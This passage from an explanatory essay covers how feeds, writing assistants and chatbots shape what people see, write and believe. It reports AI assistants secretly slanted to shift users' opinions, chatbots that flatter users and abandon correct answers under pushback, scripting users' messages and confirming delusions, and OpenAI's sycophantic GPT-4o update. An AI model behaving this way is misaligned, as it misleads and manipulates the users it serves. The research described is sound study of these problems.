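The accounts that people follow help explain the difference. The algorithmic feed showed more posts from political activists and fewer than half as many from news organizations. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists, and they would still see posts from those accounts after turning the algorithm off. At the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts that their chronological feeds would have contained was 9 percentage points (2.6 to 15.5), or 60%, higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. The algorithm had therefore changed the list of followed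 accounts, the part of the feed that users still controlled.

The gap could also reflect differences between the people in each half of the experiment. Random assignment makes each half reliable, but it doesn't cover the comparison between them, because people had chosen their original feeds themselves. Those who had actively selected the chronological feed were older and better educated, and they may also have differed in ways nobody measured. Adjusting for the known differences didn't remove the gap.

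Even so, the experiment weakens the usual reading of the Meta study. Facebook and Instagram users had used ranked feeds for years, so switching ranking off for a while could easily have no effect even if switching it on had once had a large one. European law gives users of the largest platforms a right to a feed without profiling, but this may also restore less than it appears to, because a user who returns to a chronological feed keeps a list of accounts that she built partly while using the algorithmic feed.

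The algorithm determined which accounts these people came across, and they decided for themselves to follow the activists because they liked their accounts. But few of them could have known that the selection leaned one way, or that the company had tuned it to raise engagement. We also know the direction of the shift only for X in 2023, and another platform's algorithm might favour the left or neither side.

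### Friends post less, and people watch the videos

Critics complain that Meta replaced friends' posts with strangers' videos. Meta reasonably responds that friends post less than they used to and that users prefer the videos. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted both points.

The first is at least partly right. According to an internal Instagram presentation, ranking was unlikely to have caused the fall in friends' content, and the cause was a shortage of posts to show. People now send to group chats what they would once have posted for everyone. But Meta may be partly responsible for that shortage. The court also found that the other changes, including the rise of recommended video, had helped make people reluctant to post, and that this reluctance had reinforced those changes. If Ana's baby photo appears below 1,000 clips and hardly anyone sees it, she has less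 reason to post the next one.

Users say in surveys that they want more posts from friends, but the court gave this little weight because users' behaviour suggested otherwise. When Facebook showed some people 20% more content from friends and others 20% less, the time spent on Facebook hardly changed in either group.

That result supports the court's view less than it seems to. If friends' posts make up 15% of a feed, a 20% increase takes them to only 18%, which many people wouldn't notice. And if time spent stayed the same, Meta could have given people a little more of what they asked for with almost no loss of engagement. The test measured only how long people stayed, so it can't show which feed they liked better.

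Meta's evidence on Reels is much stronger. Meta gave Reels to most Instagram users and withheld them from a comparison group. People with Reels spent almost 50% more time on Instagram, opened the app over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. The judge concluded that Meta was giving its customers what they wanted.

In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so the extra visits and the lower rate of quitting are evidence that people valued Reels and weren't merely trapped by the videos. But if time rose by 48% and visits by about 10%, the average visit became roughly a third longer. Most of the extra time therefore came from longer visits, which could mean that the feed had become more interesting or only harder to leave. Opening an app can also be a habit, in which case even the extra visits are weaker evidence of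 what people want on reflection.

The case was about antitrust, so the court didn't have to decide whether people were glad to have spent the extra time. It had good reason to distrust some of the surveys, because answers to Meta's general questions about Facebook and Instagram mostly reflected news coverage of the company. That problem applies much less to questions about particular posts, like the ones Milli and colleagues asked.

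The FTC was still pursuing its appeal in October (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026). The American Antitrust Institute (2026) wants the appeals court to throw out the judgment and has criticized the weight the judge gave to Meta's experiments on where users spend their time. Whoever wins, a more direct test of what people want would be to let them use Instagram with Reels for a month and without Reels for a month, then ask which version they want to keep.

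## Authorship: how predictive text and co-writing tools shape what people write and believe

Writing tools can influence what people say. Some offer inline suggestions, text at the cursor that the writer can accept with a keystroke, and others produce a whole draft. The writer can always type something else, but accepting the tool's text is often much easier.

### From single words to whole drafts

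*Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020) traces word prediction to aids for poor typists and people with motor impairments. Phone makers later added it to touchscreen keyboards, usually as a bar showing the three most likely next words, and it is on by default on Android and iOS phones.

For years designers kept suggestions short because reading and selecting a long one could take more time than typing the same words, as *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) explains. Better language models made longer suggestions worth reading. Smart Compose, which Google added to Gmail in 2018, completes the writer's sentence in grey text when it predicts with high confidence that the writer will accept the phrase. People can also ask a chatbot to write the whole email.

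| Tool | What the writer has usually settled beforehand | What the tool can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Word completion | The point of the sentence, and often the word | Letters, or a likely word |
| Phrase completion | The topic and the start of a sentence | Wording, and sometimes a claim |
| Whole draft | The purpose, and perhaps a few notes | Wording, claims, reasons and their order |

Suppose a resident is writing to the council about a planned cycle lane. If she types "danger" and taps "dangerous", she saves typing three letters. If she types "The cycle lane will" and the tool suggests "hurt local shops", it supplies a claim. She may well agree with it, but without the suggestion she might have written about her daughter's ride to school. Completing the word helps her write what she already meant to say, but suggesting the phrase starts to take over her judgment about what is worth saying.

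Even single-word suggestions have some effect on what people write. Arnold and colleagues had 109 people write captions for 12 photographs each, on a phone keyboard that showed suggestions always, never, or only when the system was confident. They counted a word as unpredictable if it would not have been among the three suggestions before the writer typed its first letter. Captions contained an average of 6.7 unpredictable words without suggestions and 5.6 with suggestions always visible. The system had no access to the photographs, so it might suggest "man" to someone who was looking at a baseball player and would otherwise have typed "hitter". People still strongly preferred having suggestions, and only a third as many captions contained typing errors when they had them. In a doctoral dissertation the same year, Arnold (2020) reported that suggesting phrases made writing more predictable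 than suggesting words did, and that phrases with a positive slant led people to write more positively.

A later experiment tested an assistant that nobody had slanted on purpose. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short pieces, and gave some of the participants suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Few Indian participants seem to have changed their answers, since 5 of 36 chose Christmas with AI and 3 of 24 without it.

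Their style changed more. With suggestions, Indian and American writing became more alike, mainly because the Indians moved toward the Americans' unassisted style. A program trained to distinguish Indian from American emails asking for leave was right 83% of the time when the emails were written without AI and 60% when they were written with it. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The size of the change is uncertain because the main analysis treats thousands of pairs of essays as independent evidence, although only 118 people wrote them.

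### An assistant that takes sides

Jakesch and colleagues ran the first large test of whether suggestions can change opinions as well as wording. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a post in a mock online discussion about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, a third had an assistant secretly instructed to argue that social media is good, and a third had one secretly instructed to argue that it is bad. The assistant was built on GPT-3, an early large language model. Whenever a participant paused for three quarters of a second, it suggested a sentence or two, which the participant could accept word by word. Another 500 people then judged which side each sentence in the replies supported.

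Unaided writers argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. Each version of the assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence would argue for the view it promoted. For the favourable assistant, doubling the odds implies a rise from 28% to about 44%, which is less than double the percentage.

People's opinions also shifted, though by less. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The shift was small, at 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

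Participants wrote 63% of the sentences themselves, about 25% were a mixture, and 11.5% came entirely from the assistant. The assistant most affected the writing of people who finished in less than 160 seconds, so convenience explains part of its influence. But people who took four to six minutes also clearly favored the assistant's side.

Few participants noticed the slant. Ten percent of those who already agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed with it said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Only about a third of those who agreed and a fifth of those who disagreed thought it had influenced their argument.

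An important limitation of the experiment is that people with the assistant also read arguments the others never saw, so a leaflet making the same points might have changed their minds just as much. The experiment also covered only one topic, on which many people were undecided, and did not record anyone's opinion beforehand.

### More topics, and a comparison with plain reading

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including most of the earlier team, dealt with all three problems in a follow-up published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The study covered 2,582 people in two experiments. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments in detail.

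In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some had an AI assistant that favoured the tests, some wrote unaided, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing unaided. The assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone can't account for the whole shift.

Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of assistant users who accepted none of its words, so they had not simply ignored the text they refused. These people were not a random sample of assistant users. However, in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text, so those who accept nothing should, if anything, be harder to persuade.

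In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with a slanted assistant shifted toward its side, while the opinions of those without one did not. About three quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

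These results are good evidence that a slanted writing tool can change opinions on several kinds of issue. They are much weaker evidence about the tools most people use, because the researchers made their assistants far more one-sided than an ordinary product is likely to be. In the 2023 experiment, judges found that 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested argued for the intended side. Hidden instructions were enough to create this slant, so a company or government could easily build such a tool. An ordinary email assistant, however, probably has a weaker slant that varies with the topic.

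No one knows how long the shift lasts either, because participants used the assistant only once and the researchers measured only short-term effects. Jakesch and colleagues thought the change in their participants was probably temporary, but they also point out that real users return to the same tool repeatedly, which might deepen the effect. The effect might equally fade as people get used to the suggestions, and only a study lasting months could show which happens.

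### Reacting instead of composing

It may seem odd that an assistant can sway people who accept so little of its text. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, looked for an explanation by interviewing 19 people who had just written about social media with a slanted assistant. The interviewer replayed each session on screen and stopped at key moments to ask what the person had been thinking. Their accounts suggest a common sequence:

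1. The writer pauses to think, and a suggestion appears before she has finished the thought. One participant described the effect as "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."
2. She asks herself whether she agrees with the suggestion, which takes less effort than working out what she thinks. Rough agreement is often enough. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong".
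3. She makes the text her own by rewording it or adding an example from her life, and usually keeps its main point.

Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing. It sometimes happened even when participants rejected a suggestion, because some kept their own opinion but went on to argue against what they had just read, so the suggestion still determined what they wrote about.

Participants still felt in control because they could reject or rewrite any suggestion. That was true, but they could judge only the suggestions that appeared, just as Joan chose freely but only from the travel tool's first six hotels. Trust could also build within minutes. One participant read the first few suggestions in full, then began pressing the tab key before reaching the end of later ones.

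Interviews depend on people's memory of their own thoughts, even with a replay. Bhat and colleagues therefore also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions. These came from the 2023 experiment, so they help explain its results but don't independently confirm them. On average, writers with the assistant took 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. They had suggestions on screen for about 110 seconds of a 250-second session. If the unaided writers had received suggestions whenever they paused, they would have had them on screen for 72 seconds. Much of the time saved on typing therefore seems to have gone into reading.

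In the logs, suggested topics also appeared in sentences that people wrote themselves. Addiction and distraction accounted for 19% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 15% of the text in the resulting essays, and the writers typed about half of that text unaided. Across all topics, people who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had four times the odds of writing about it, and 1.65 times the odds of doing so in their own words.

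Part of that link must come from writers influencing the suggestions, because the assistant continued whatever they had begun. Someone who opens with addiction will see more suggestions about addiction. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. There too, people with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, while people with the favourable one wrote more about staying connected across the world.

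### When AI writes the whole paragraph

A person who asks a chatbot for a draft gets all the claims at once and can compare them with what she meant to say. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of how well people do this, with 2,939 writers and 11,091 readers who rated the texts. The studies used ordinary 2025 versions of Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT, with no instruction to take a side.

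In the main study, 1,501 British adults each considered three political propositions, such as making Covid vaccination compulsory. For each, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. An AI model then wrote its own paragraph based on only one of these three inputs. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then choose which version they would use to explain their view to someone.

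Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of those edits were minor. They preferred the AI's version in 63% of cases and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written their own paragraph, so they weren't choosing the AI's to save effort.

Readers then rated the paragraphs on 29 qualities without knowing that AI was involved. Röttger and colleagues left out cases where the writer had preferred the human version, since in real life that writer would not have sent the AI version. They use "distortion" to mean any systematic difference in how readers saw the two versions. The table shows four distortions and how acceptable writers said they would find each.

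| With AI, the writer's text or opinion seemed | Average change, on a 0–100 scale | Acceptability to writers, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Writers also seemed more confident (by 7.8 points), more optimistic (9.6) and less angry (3.7), and readers guessed that they were better educated and richer. All three models changed readers' impressions in similar ways. The changes were largest for people whose own writing was weakest. Those whose paragraphs had seemed least confident gained 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained fewer than 3.

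Asking the model to polish a full paragraph also changed readers' impressions of the writer less than asking it to draft one from limited material, but still noticeably. Across the 20 qualities that readers rated from 0 to 100, the average change was about 10 points when the model had only the rating or the bullet points. It fell to 6.0 points when the model had the full paragraph and was asked to improve it, and to 4.8 when it was asked to rewrite it.

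"Distortion" may be too strong a word for some of this, because it implies that the unaided paragraph represents the writer accurately. Someone with firm views may write timidly, and a paragraph that makes her sound firmer would then be more accurate. To check, researchers could compare readers' impressions of each version with the agreement rating the writer gave at the start. This defence doesn't apply to the guesses about education and income, since using a chatbot doesn't change either.

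Two further studies with 8,798 new readers tested whether these impressions affect what people do and think. In one, each reader had 20 pence and could pass some of it to a paragraph's author. The author would receive three times that amount and could return some of it, so passing on more money showed more trust. Readers gave 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In the other study, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than unassisted ones did.

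Both effects were largest where AI had most changed how the writer came across, and AI gave no clear persuasive advantage where it had changed this little. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the effects come specifically from AI that distorts how writers come across. But their measure of distortion also counts gains in clarity and information, which were largest for weak writers. Readers may have trusted and believed the paragraphs more because they were clearer and more informative.

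### Why warnings didn't help

Telling people about the problem made little difference in two studies. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it straight afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift in opinion. Röttger and colleagues showed pop-up notices to 669 new writers, who had to acknowledge them before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing a version. Some of the notices stated that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme. Writers edited no more often than before and preferred the AI's version about as often.

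Röttger and colleagues' result doesn't justify their inference that ignorance is unlikely to explain why writers accept the AI's text. A notice about what AI tends to do doesn't show the writer whether or where a particular paragraph exaggerates. An average difference of 4.5 points is hard to spot in a single text, especially for its author, who already knows what she meant. She could take the warning seriously, reread the paragraph, find nothing wrong and leave it alone. Similarly, the students in Skitka's flight simulator gained nothing from seeing the word "Verify" beside each prompt.

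Williams-Ceci told Dolan that warnings might work only if they appear alongside the biased suggestions. Writers could also see how strangers rated their own paragraph and the AI's version before choosing between them. If they still chose the AI's version, it would be much clearer that they had accepted the exaggeration to get better prose.

Changing the model worked better but had a drawback. In a study with 769 more writers, Röttger and colleagues first told the model to preserve the writer's position. Its paragraphs still made writers seem 6.2 points more extreme, compared with 7.4 without the instruction, and that difference could be due to chance. They then had the model write several versions of each paragraph. A program trained on readers' ratings predicted the position each version would convey and picked the one closest to its prediction for the writer's own paragraph. This cut the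 exaggeration to 3.4 points.

However, writers now preferred the AI's paragraph in 49% of cases, down from 59%. The selected versions also made them seem less confident, clear and knowledgeable than the usual AI text did. Readers tend to see writers who sound extreme as confident and clear too, so it is hard to make a writer sound less extreme without making them sound less confident and clear. A company that judges its assistant by how often people accept its text would count the more faithful version as a failure.

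### When the AI says it better

In 52% of the cases where writers in the main study preferred the AI's paragraph to their own, they said it was because the AI's paragraph better reflected their opinion. That is about a third of all cases. If these writers are right, the tool did what a good editor does, and it would be strange to say they had lost authorship of their views.

They could well be right. People often recognize their own opinion in somebody else's words, and nobody thinks less of them for signing a petition that a neighbour drafted. Someone writing in a second language may know what she thinks but not how to phrase it. The resident may feel strongly about the cycle lane but struggle to start writing. For such people, a draft that says what they mean increases their agency.

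Writers can judge whether a text matches their opinion only after reading it, and reading it may have changed that opinion. Their sincere agreement therefore doesn't prove that they held the opinion first. Jakesch and colleagues assigned their assistants at random, so some of the people who ended up saying that social media is good for society would have said something else if they had been given the critical assistant. Most would have thought that assistant reasonable too.

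Writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues were better placed to judge, because they had written down their reasons before seeing the AI's and could compare the two. It is still puzzling that most of them preferred the model's paragraph when it had received only a number from 0 to 100 and had to supply every reason itself. The model may have produced the same reasons, since people on one side of an issue often share them. Or the writers may have found its reasons better than theirs and adopted them on the spot. That is an ordinary way to change one's mind, but it would mean the paragraph hadn't expressed the opinion they already had.

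Handing over the wording of a text is different from handing over its reasons or its position. The resident loses little by handing over the wording of her letter, provided the new wording doesn't make her sound more certain than she is. The reasons matter more, and she can test whether they are hers by imagining that a councillor asks her to explain them. If the letter is about local shops and she finds herself talking about her daughter's ride to school, the letter doesn't give her real reasons. The position matters most. To tell whether it is hers, she would have to know whether a letter taking the other side would have satisfied her just as well, and she can no longer find that out once she has read the first one.

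Authorship also usually combines responsibility for a text with evidence about its writer, and AI can separate the two. By signing the letter, the resident takes responsibility for it, as a politician does for a speech that an aide wrote. But readers also treat a letter as evidence of how much its writer knows and how strongly she feels, and a letter she fully endorses can still mislead the council about either. This may matter even more for a message of condolence, because the effort of writing is part of what the recipient values.

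The resident can partly protect herself by deciding what she thinks before she opens the tool. Mor Naaman, who worked on both experiments with slanted assistants, told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the original idea was his. His notes also give him something to check the AI's text against.

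## Deference: asking a chatbot what to think and do

Mor Naaman's habit of writing down his own thoughts before asking AI for help works for people who have already formed some, but many people turn to a chatbot earlier, to find out what to think. They ask whether a friend behaved badly, or whether to leave a partner or take a job. They are deferring to the chatbot if they accept its answer instead of making their own judgment. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) estimates that people seek personal guidance in about 6% of conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. Three quarters of these conversations are about health, careers, relationships or money.

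Overreliance is hard to judge when people ask a chatbot what to think or do. If a commuter follows a bad route suggestion and arrives late, a researcher can count the mistake. But if a woman asks whether to forgive her sister, researchers have no correct answer to check the advice against. The best answer depends on what she values and on things she may have left out of her account, and she will only see how one choice turns out. If the sisters make up, the advice may have been good, or she may have been about to call anyway. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines how people ask and how much of the judgment they hand over, without scoring the outcome.

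People have handed over such questions for thousands of years. Cheng and colleagues point out that the oracle at Delphi gave ambiguous replies, so visitors still had to interpret them. Even a coin toss can help people see what they want. In one experiment that Cheng and colleagues cite, people's feelings about the result matched the preferences they had stated beforehand, so someone who is disappointed by heads has learned that she wanted tails. Unlike a coin, a chatbot also gives reasons, and these can change what a person wants.

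### Situational disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues judge a conversation by where it leaves the person. They call someone situationally disempowered to the extent that:

- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- their value judgments are inauthentic, meaning that they don't reflect what the person really values;
- their actions are misaligned with their values.

They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince him that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure him into putting jobs above wildlife when he cares more about wildlife. Or it could draft a public comment that misstates his position, which he sends because he is short of time. The word "situational" means that the test takes a person's circumstances as given. Even a prisoner can understand his situation and act on his values within it.

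By this test, deference disempowers only when it leads to false beliefs, borrowed values or actions that go against the person's own values. Children defer to their parents without necessarily being disempowered, and a patient who follows her doctor's advice may be doing exactly what she would want on reflection. Sharma and colleagues also distinguish disempowerment from diminished agency, meaning a reduced ability to act effectively. Someone can be disempowered and still very effectively pursue aims that a manipulator gave her. But agency is often defined to include forming one's own aims, and in that sense she has lost some agency too.

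The framework requires deciding which values are authentic, which is difficult. People often discover what they care about by talking, and a friend who persuades someone to care about wetlands hasn't disempowered that person. Researchers can't tell from a transcript whether a chatbot helped a user find a value or replaced one. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measure the potential for disempowerment. They compare it to the power of a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about the illness, but may use that power entirely in the patient's interest.

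### One week of conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues applied the framework to 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. A small Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger one rated the rest for each kind of distortion and summarized groups of similar conversations. The table gives the rates from Anthropic's summary of the research.

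| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In a case rated mild, Claude might only let a wrong statistic pass, or a user might only ask whether to send a message now. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a delusion about a government plot, or a user might let it make decisions across many areas of her life. Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

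These figures are rough. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "mild" and "moderate" as a match. Severe cases are also so rare that if the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 10,000 as severe for actions, those mistakes would make up more than half of the severe cases in the last row. The filter, on the other hand, missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

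The topic made a large difference. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations. A low overall average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who uses Claude mainly to discuss her marriage. Flagged conversations were also more common among users who were in crisis, emotionally attached to Claude or unable to manage without it.

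Distorted beliefs came mostly from Claude agreeing with what users already thought, and seldom from Claude inventing facts. For value judgments, users typically asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude judged them or someone it knew only from their description, such as a "toxic" partner. When users wanted help with what to do, Claude most often wrote a complete script. In some conversations it wrote every message to a romantic interest, including the emojis, and added instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours", and the user came back for the next message.

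Some users later regretted sending such messages. One group of about 50 conversations included remarks like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". About one conversation in 5,600 showed signs that the user had acted against their own values, and about one in 2,100 showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Both figures probably understate the problem, because people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot. But the researchers didn't interview anyone, and regret after a rejection doesn't prove that the message was inauthentic, since people also regret messages they wrote themselves.

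### More flagged conversations, and higher ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied trends using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June, but stayed below 10%.

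Changes in the topics people discussed can't fully explain the rise, because it also occurred within the riskiest topics. It began around the time Anthropic released new models, but it continued over several months, whereas a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The people who leave ratings may also have changed. For example, if models got better at ordinary tasks and fewer people complained about failures, personal conversations would make up a larger share of the sample. The data can't separate these explanations.

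Flagged conversations got a higher share of thumbs up than average for all three kinds of distortion. The share fell below average when the conversation contained signs that a user had acted on the advice or adopted a value judgment against their own values. This drop is partly circular, because the researchers counted regret as one of those signs. When users had adopted a false belief, their ratings stayed above average, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

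The ratings don't show that people like being disempowered. People rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated the same conversations with a more cautious chatbot. They may just have been grateful for help with something that mattered to them. Still, a thumbs up is a poor test of personal advice, because most users give it before they know how the advice turned out.

### How training on approval can reward agreement

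Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as inappropriate agreement, since a chatbot that agrees with a true claim is only being accurate.

Developers train chatbots using scores from a preference model, which predicts what people will like. Suppose a user asks whether she was right to stop speaking to her brother, and 30 of a chatbot's 100 possible answers simply take her side. If six of the ten highest-scoring answers take her side, training the chatbot to write more answers like those ten will raise the share from 30% toward 60%. If only two of the ten do, the same training will lower it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the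 highest-scoring ones. The people whose ratings trained the preference model may have preferred a warm tone that often comes with flattery, rather than the flattery itself.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Some expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI released it. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it within four days. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse. It also admitted that it had not tested specifically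 for sycophancy before release.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models would reward disempowering answers. They generated 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw such answers from a model. Claude then wrote 32 answers to each, and the preference model picked the one it scored highest from samples of increasing size. The share of disempowering answers among its picks hardly changed as the samples grew. This suggests that the preference model didn't strongly favour disempowering answers, but it didn't discourage them either, although Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model that graded the answers for disempowerment sometimes treated identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best", and this unreliability could have hidden a small effect.

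Cheng and colleagues found a small difference between the chatbot answers people like and the ones they think would help them reason. They retrained four small models to leave more of the judgment to the user, then showed 198 people answers from before and after the retraining. People chose the less directive answer 46% of the time when asked only which they preferred, and 53% of the time when asked which they would prefer if they wanted to reason about the situation themselves. A company that asks users only which answer they prefer will get slightly more directive chatbots, even if many of those users would rather think for themselves.

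But approval can't be the whole explanation for sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta examined three collections of human preferences and found that people favoured the more agreeable answer only slightly, and often when the user was right. The results were less reassuring for moral and interpersonal claims that a grading model judged invalid. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two chatbots' answers, the more agreeable answer to such a claim won 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, the less agreeable answer won slightly more often, by 2 points. Whether human feedback rewards agreement with invalid claims seems to depend a lot on who gives it and what they think they are judging.

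Other researchers have studied when in training sycophancy appears. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three openly documented models before and after preference training. The models' sycophancy scores before this training were already at least 92% of their scores afterwards, and the training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that during the initial training on text, models already learn to lean toward an answer the user suggests. The tendency to give up a correct answer because the user objects mostly appears later, when developers turn the model into a chatbot. All these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose developers may train them differently.

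Giving way to objections is a particular problem when chatbots give personal advice. In Anthropic's study of guidance, users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% on other topics. Sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back. Overall, Claude was sycophantic in 25% of relationship conversations and 38% of those about spirituality. A chatbot's memory of the user may make sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

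Developers can reduce sycophancy. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship dilemmas in which users pushed back, and in a deliberately difficult test it was sycophantic about half as often as the previous version. Other things had also changed between the two versions, so the new training may not account for the whole reduction. But a chatbot that frankly tells a woman she treated her sister badly has still made the judgment for her, and if she accepts it without thinking it over, she has deferred to the chatbot as much as if it had flattered her.

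### Decision-maker or strategist

Cheng and colleagues measure this handover directly by sorting personal questions into four pairs of roles that a user can give a chatbot. In each pair, there is one role where the user hands over the judgment and one where the user keeps it. They call the first kind using the chatbot as an oracle.

| What the user is doing | Hands over the judgment | Keeps the judgment |
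|---|---|---|
| Understanding people | Interpreter: asks whether a friend's text means she is upset | Contextualizer: asks for several ways to read the text |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: asks whether a manager was unfair | Deliberator: asks what would make the criticism fair or unfair |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: asks for a plan for the evening | Strategist: asks for some options for the evening |
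| Writing | Ghost-writer: asks for an email requesting an extension | Editor: asks for a shorter version of her own email |

The plan for the evening, the researchers' own example of treating a chatbot as a decision-maker, looks harmless. Someone who doesn't mind how she spends the evening loses nothing that matters to her. The ghost-writer's client may also have decided everything important already, including that she needs an extension and why. A user who asks what she should do may treat the answer as one suggestion among several, much as she would a friend's. Cheng and colleagues accept that a prompt doesn't show what someone does with the answer, and they don't try to say which questions people should decide for themselves.

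Users who keep the judgment for themselves also have less control than it seems, because a chatbot acting as strategist still decides which options they see, as Joan's travel tool did when it ranked hotels. The roles are based on how people phrase their requests, which is only a rough guide to who ends up deciding.

To see how real use has changed, the researchers asked people to donate their chat histories. A program sorted the messages into roles, and the donors shared only the labels. Of the 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified because they used ChatGPT or Claude regularly for personal matters and had enough past conversations. Fifty-two completed the study, contributing 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. They were heavy users who didn't mind uploading their histories, so they may differ a lot from other people.

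Oracle requests made up a growing share of these people's personal questions (the correlation with time was 0.80). Requests for decisions and interpretations became more common, while requests for options became less common. The evidence is weaker across all messages, which include factual questions and coding. Oracle requests rose from 7.3% of all messages in the first three months to 13.0% in the last three, but this trend could be due to chance. The first figure represents about six requests among 82 messages from three people, while the last comes from 23,714 messages from all 52 donors. Part of the apparent change could therefore be a difference between a few early users and everyone who joined later.

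The trend also differed by topic. In the last two years of the donors' data, requests for decisions became more common in messages about work but not in those about relationships. Requests for the chatbot to judge something became more common in both. Requests for ghost-writing became less common in both, and the odds that a message about relationships asked for it more than halved each year.

### What people think they ask for

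Before seeing the analysis, donors ranked how often they had used AI in each role. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named the role they used most. They tended to underestimate how often they used AI in roles where they handed over their judgment. As a group, they ranked "decision-maker" fourth, but it was the most common role in their logs. "Deliberator", which they ranked second, was actually second to last.

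This result is a little better than it looks. Guessing at random among eight roles would give six or seven correct answers, so the donors did better than chance. The roles are also hard to tell apart, and two expert annotators agreed only moderately well when sorting a sample of messages. The survey asked about the past six months, while the logs covered up to nearly four years, so some donors may have described their recent habits accurately. Still, confusion alone would not easily explain why the donors' answers leaned consistently toward the more flattering roles.

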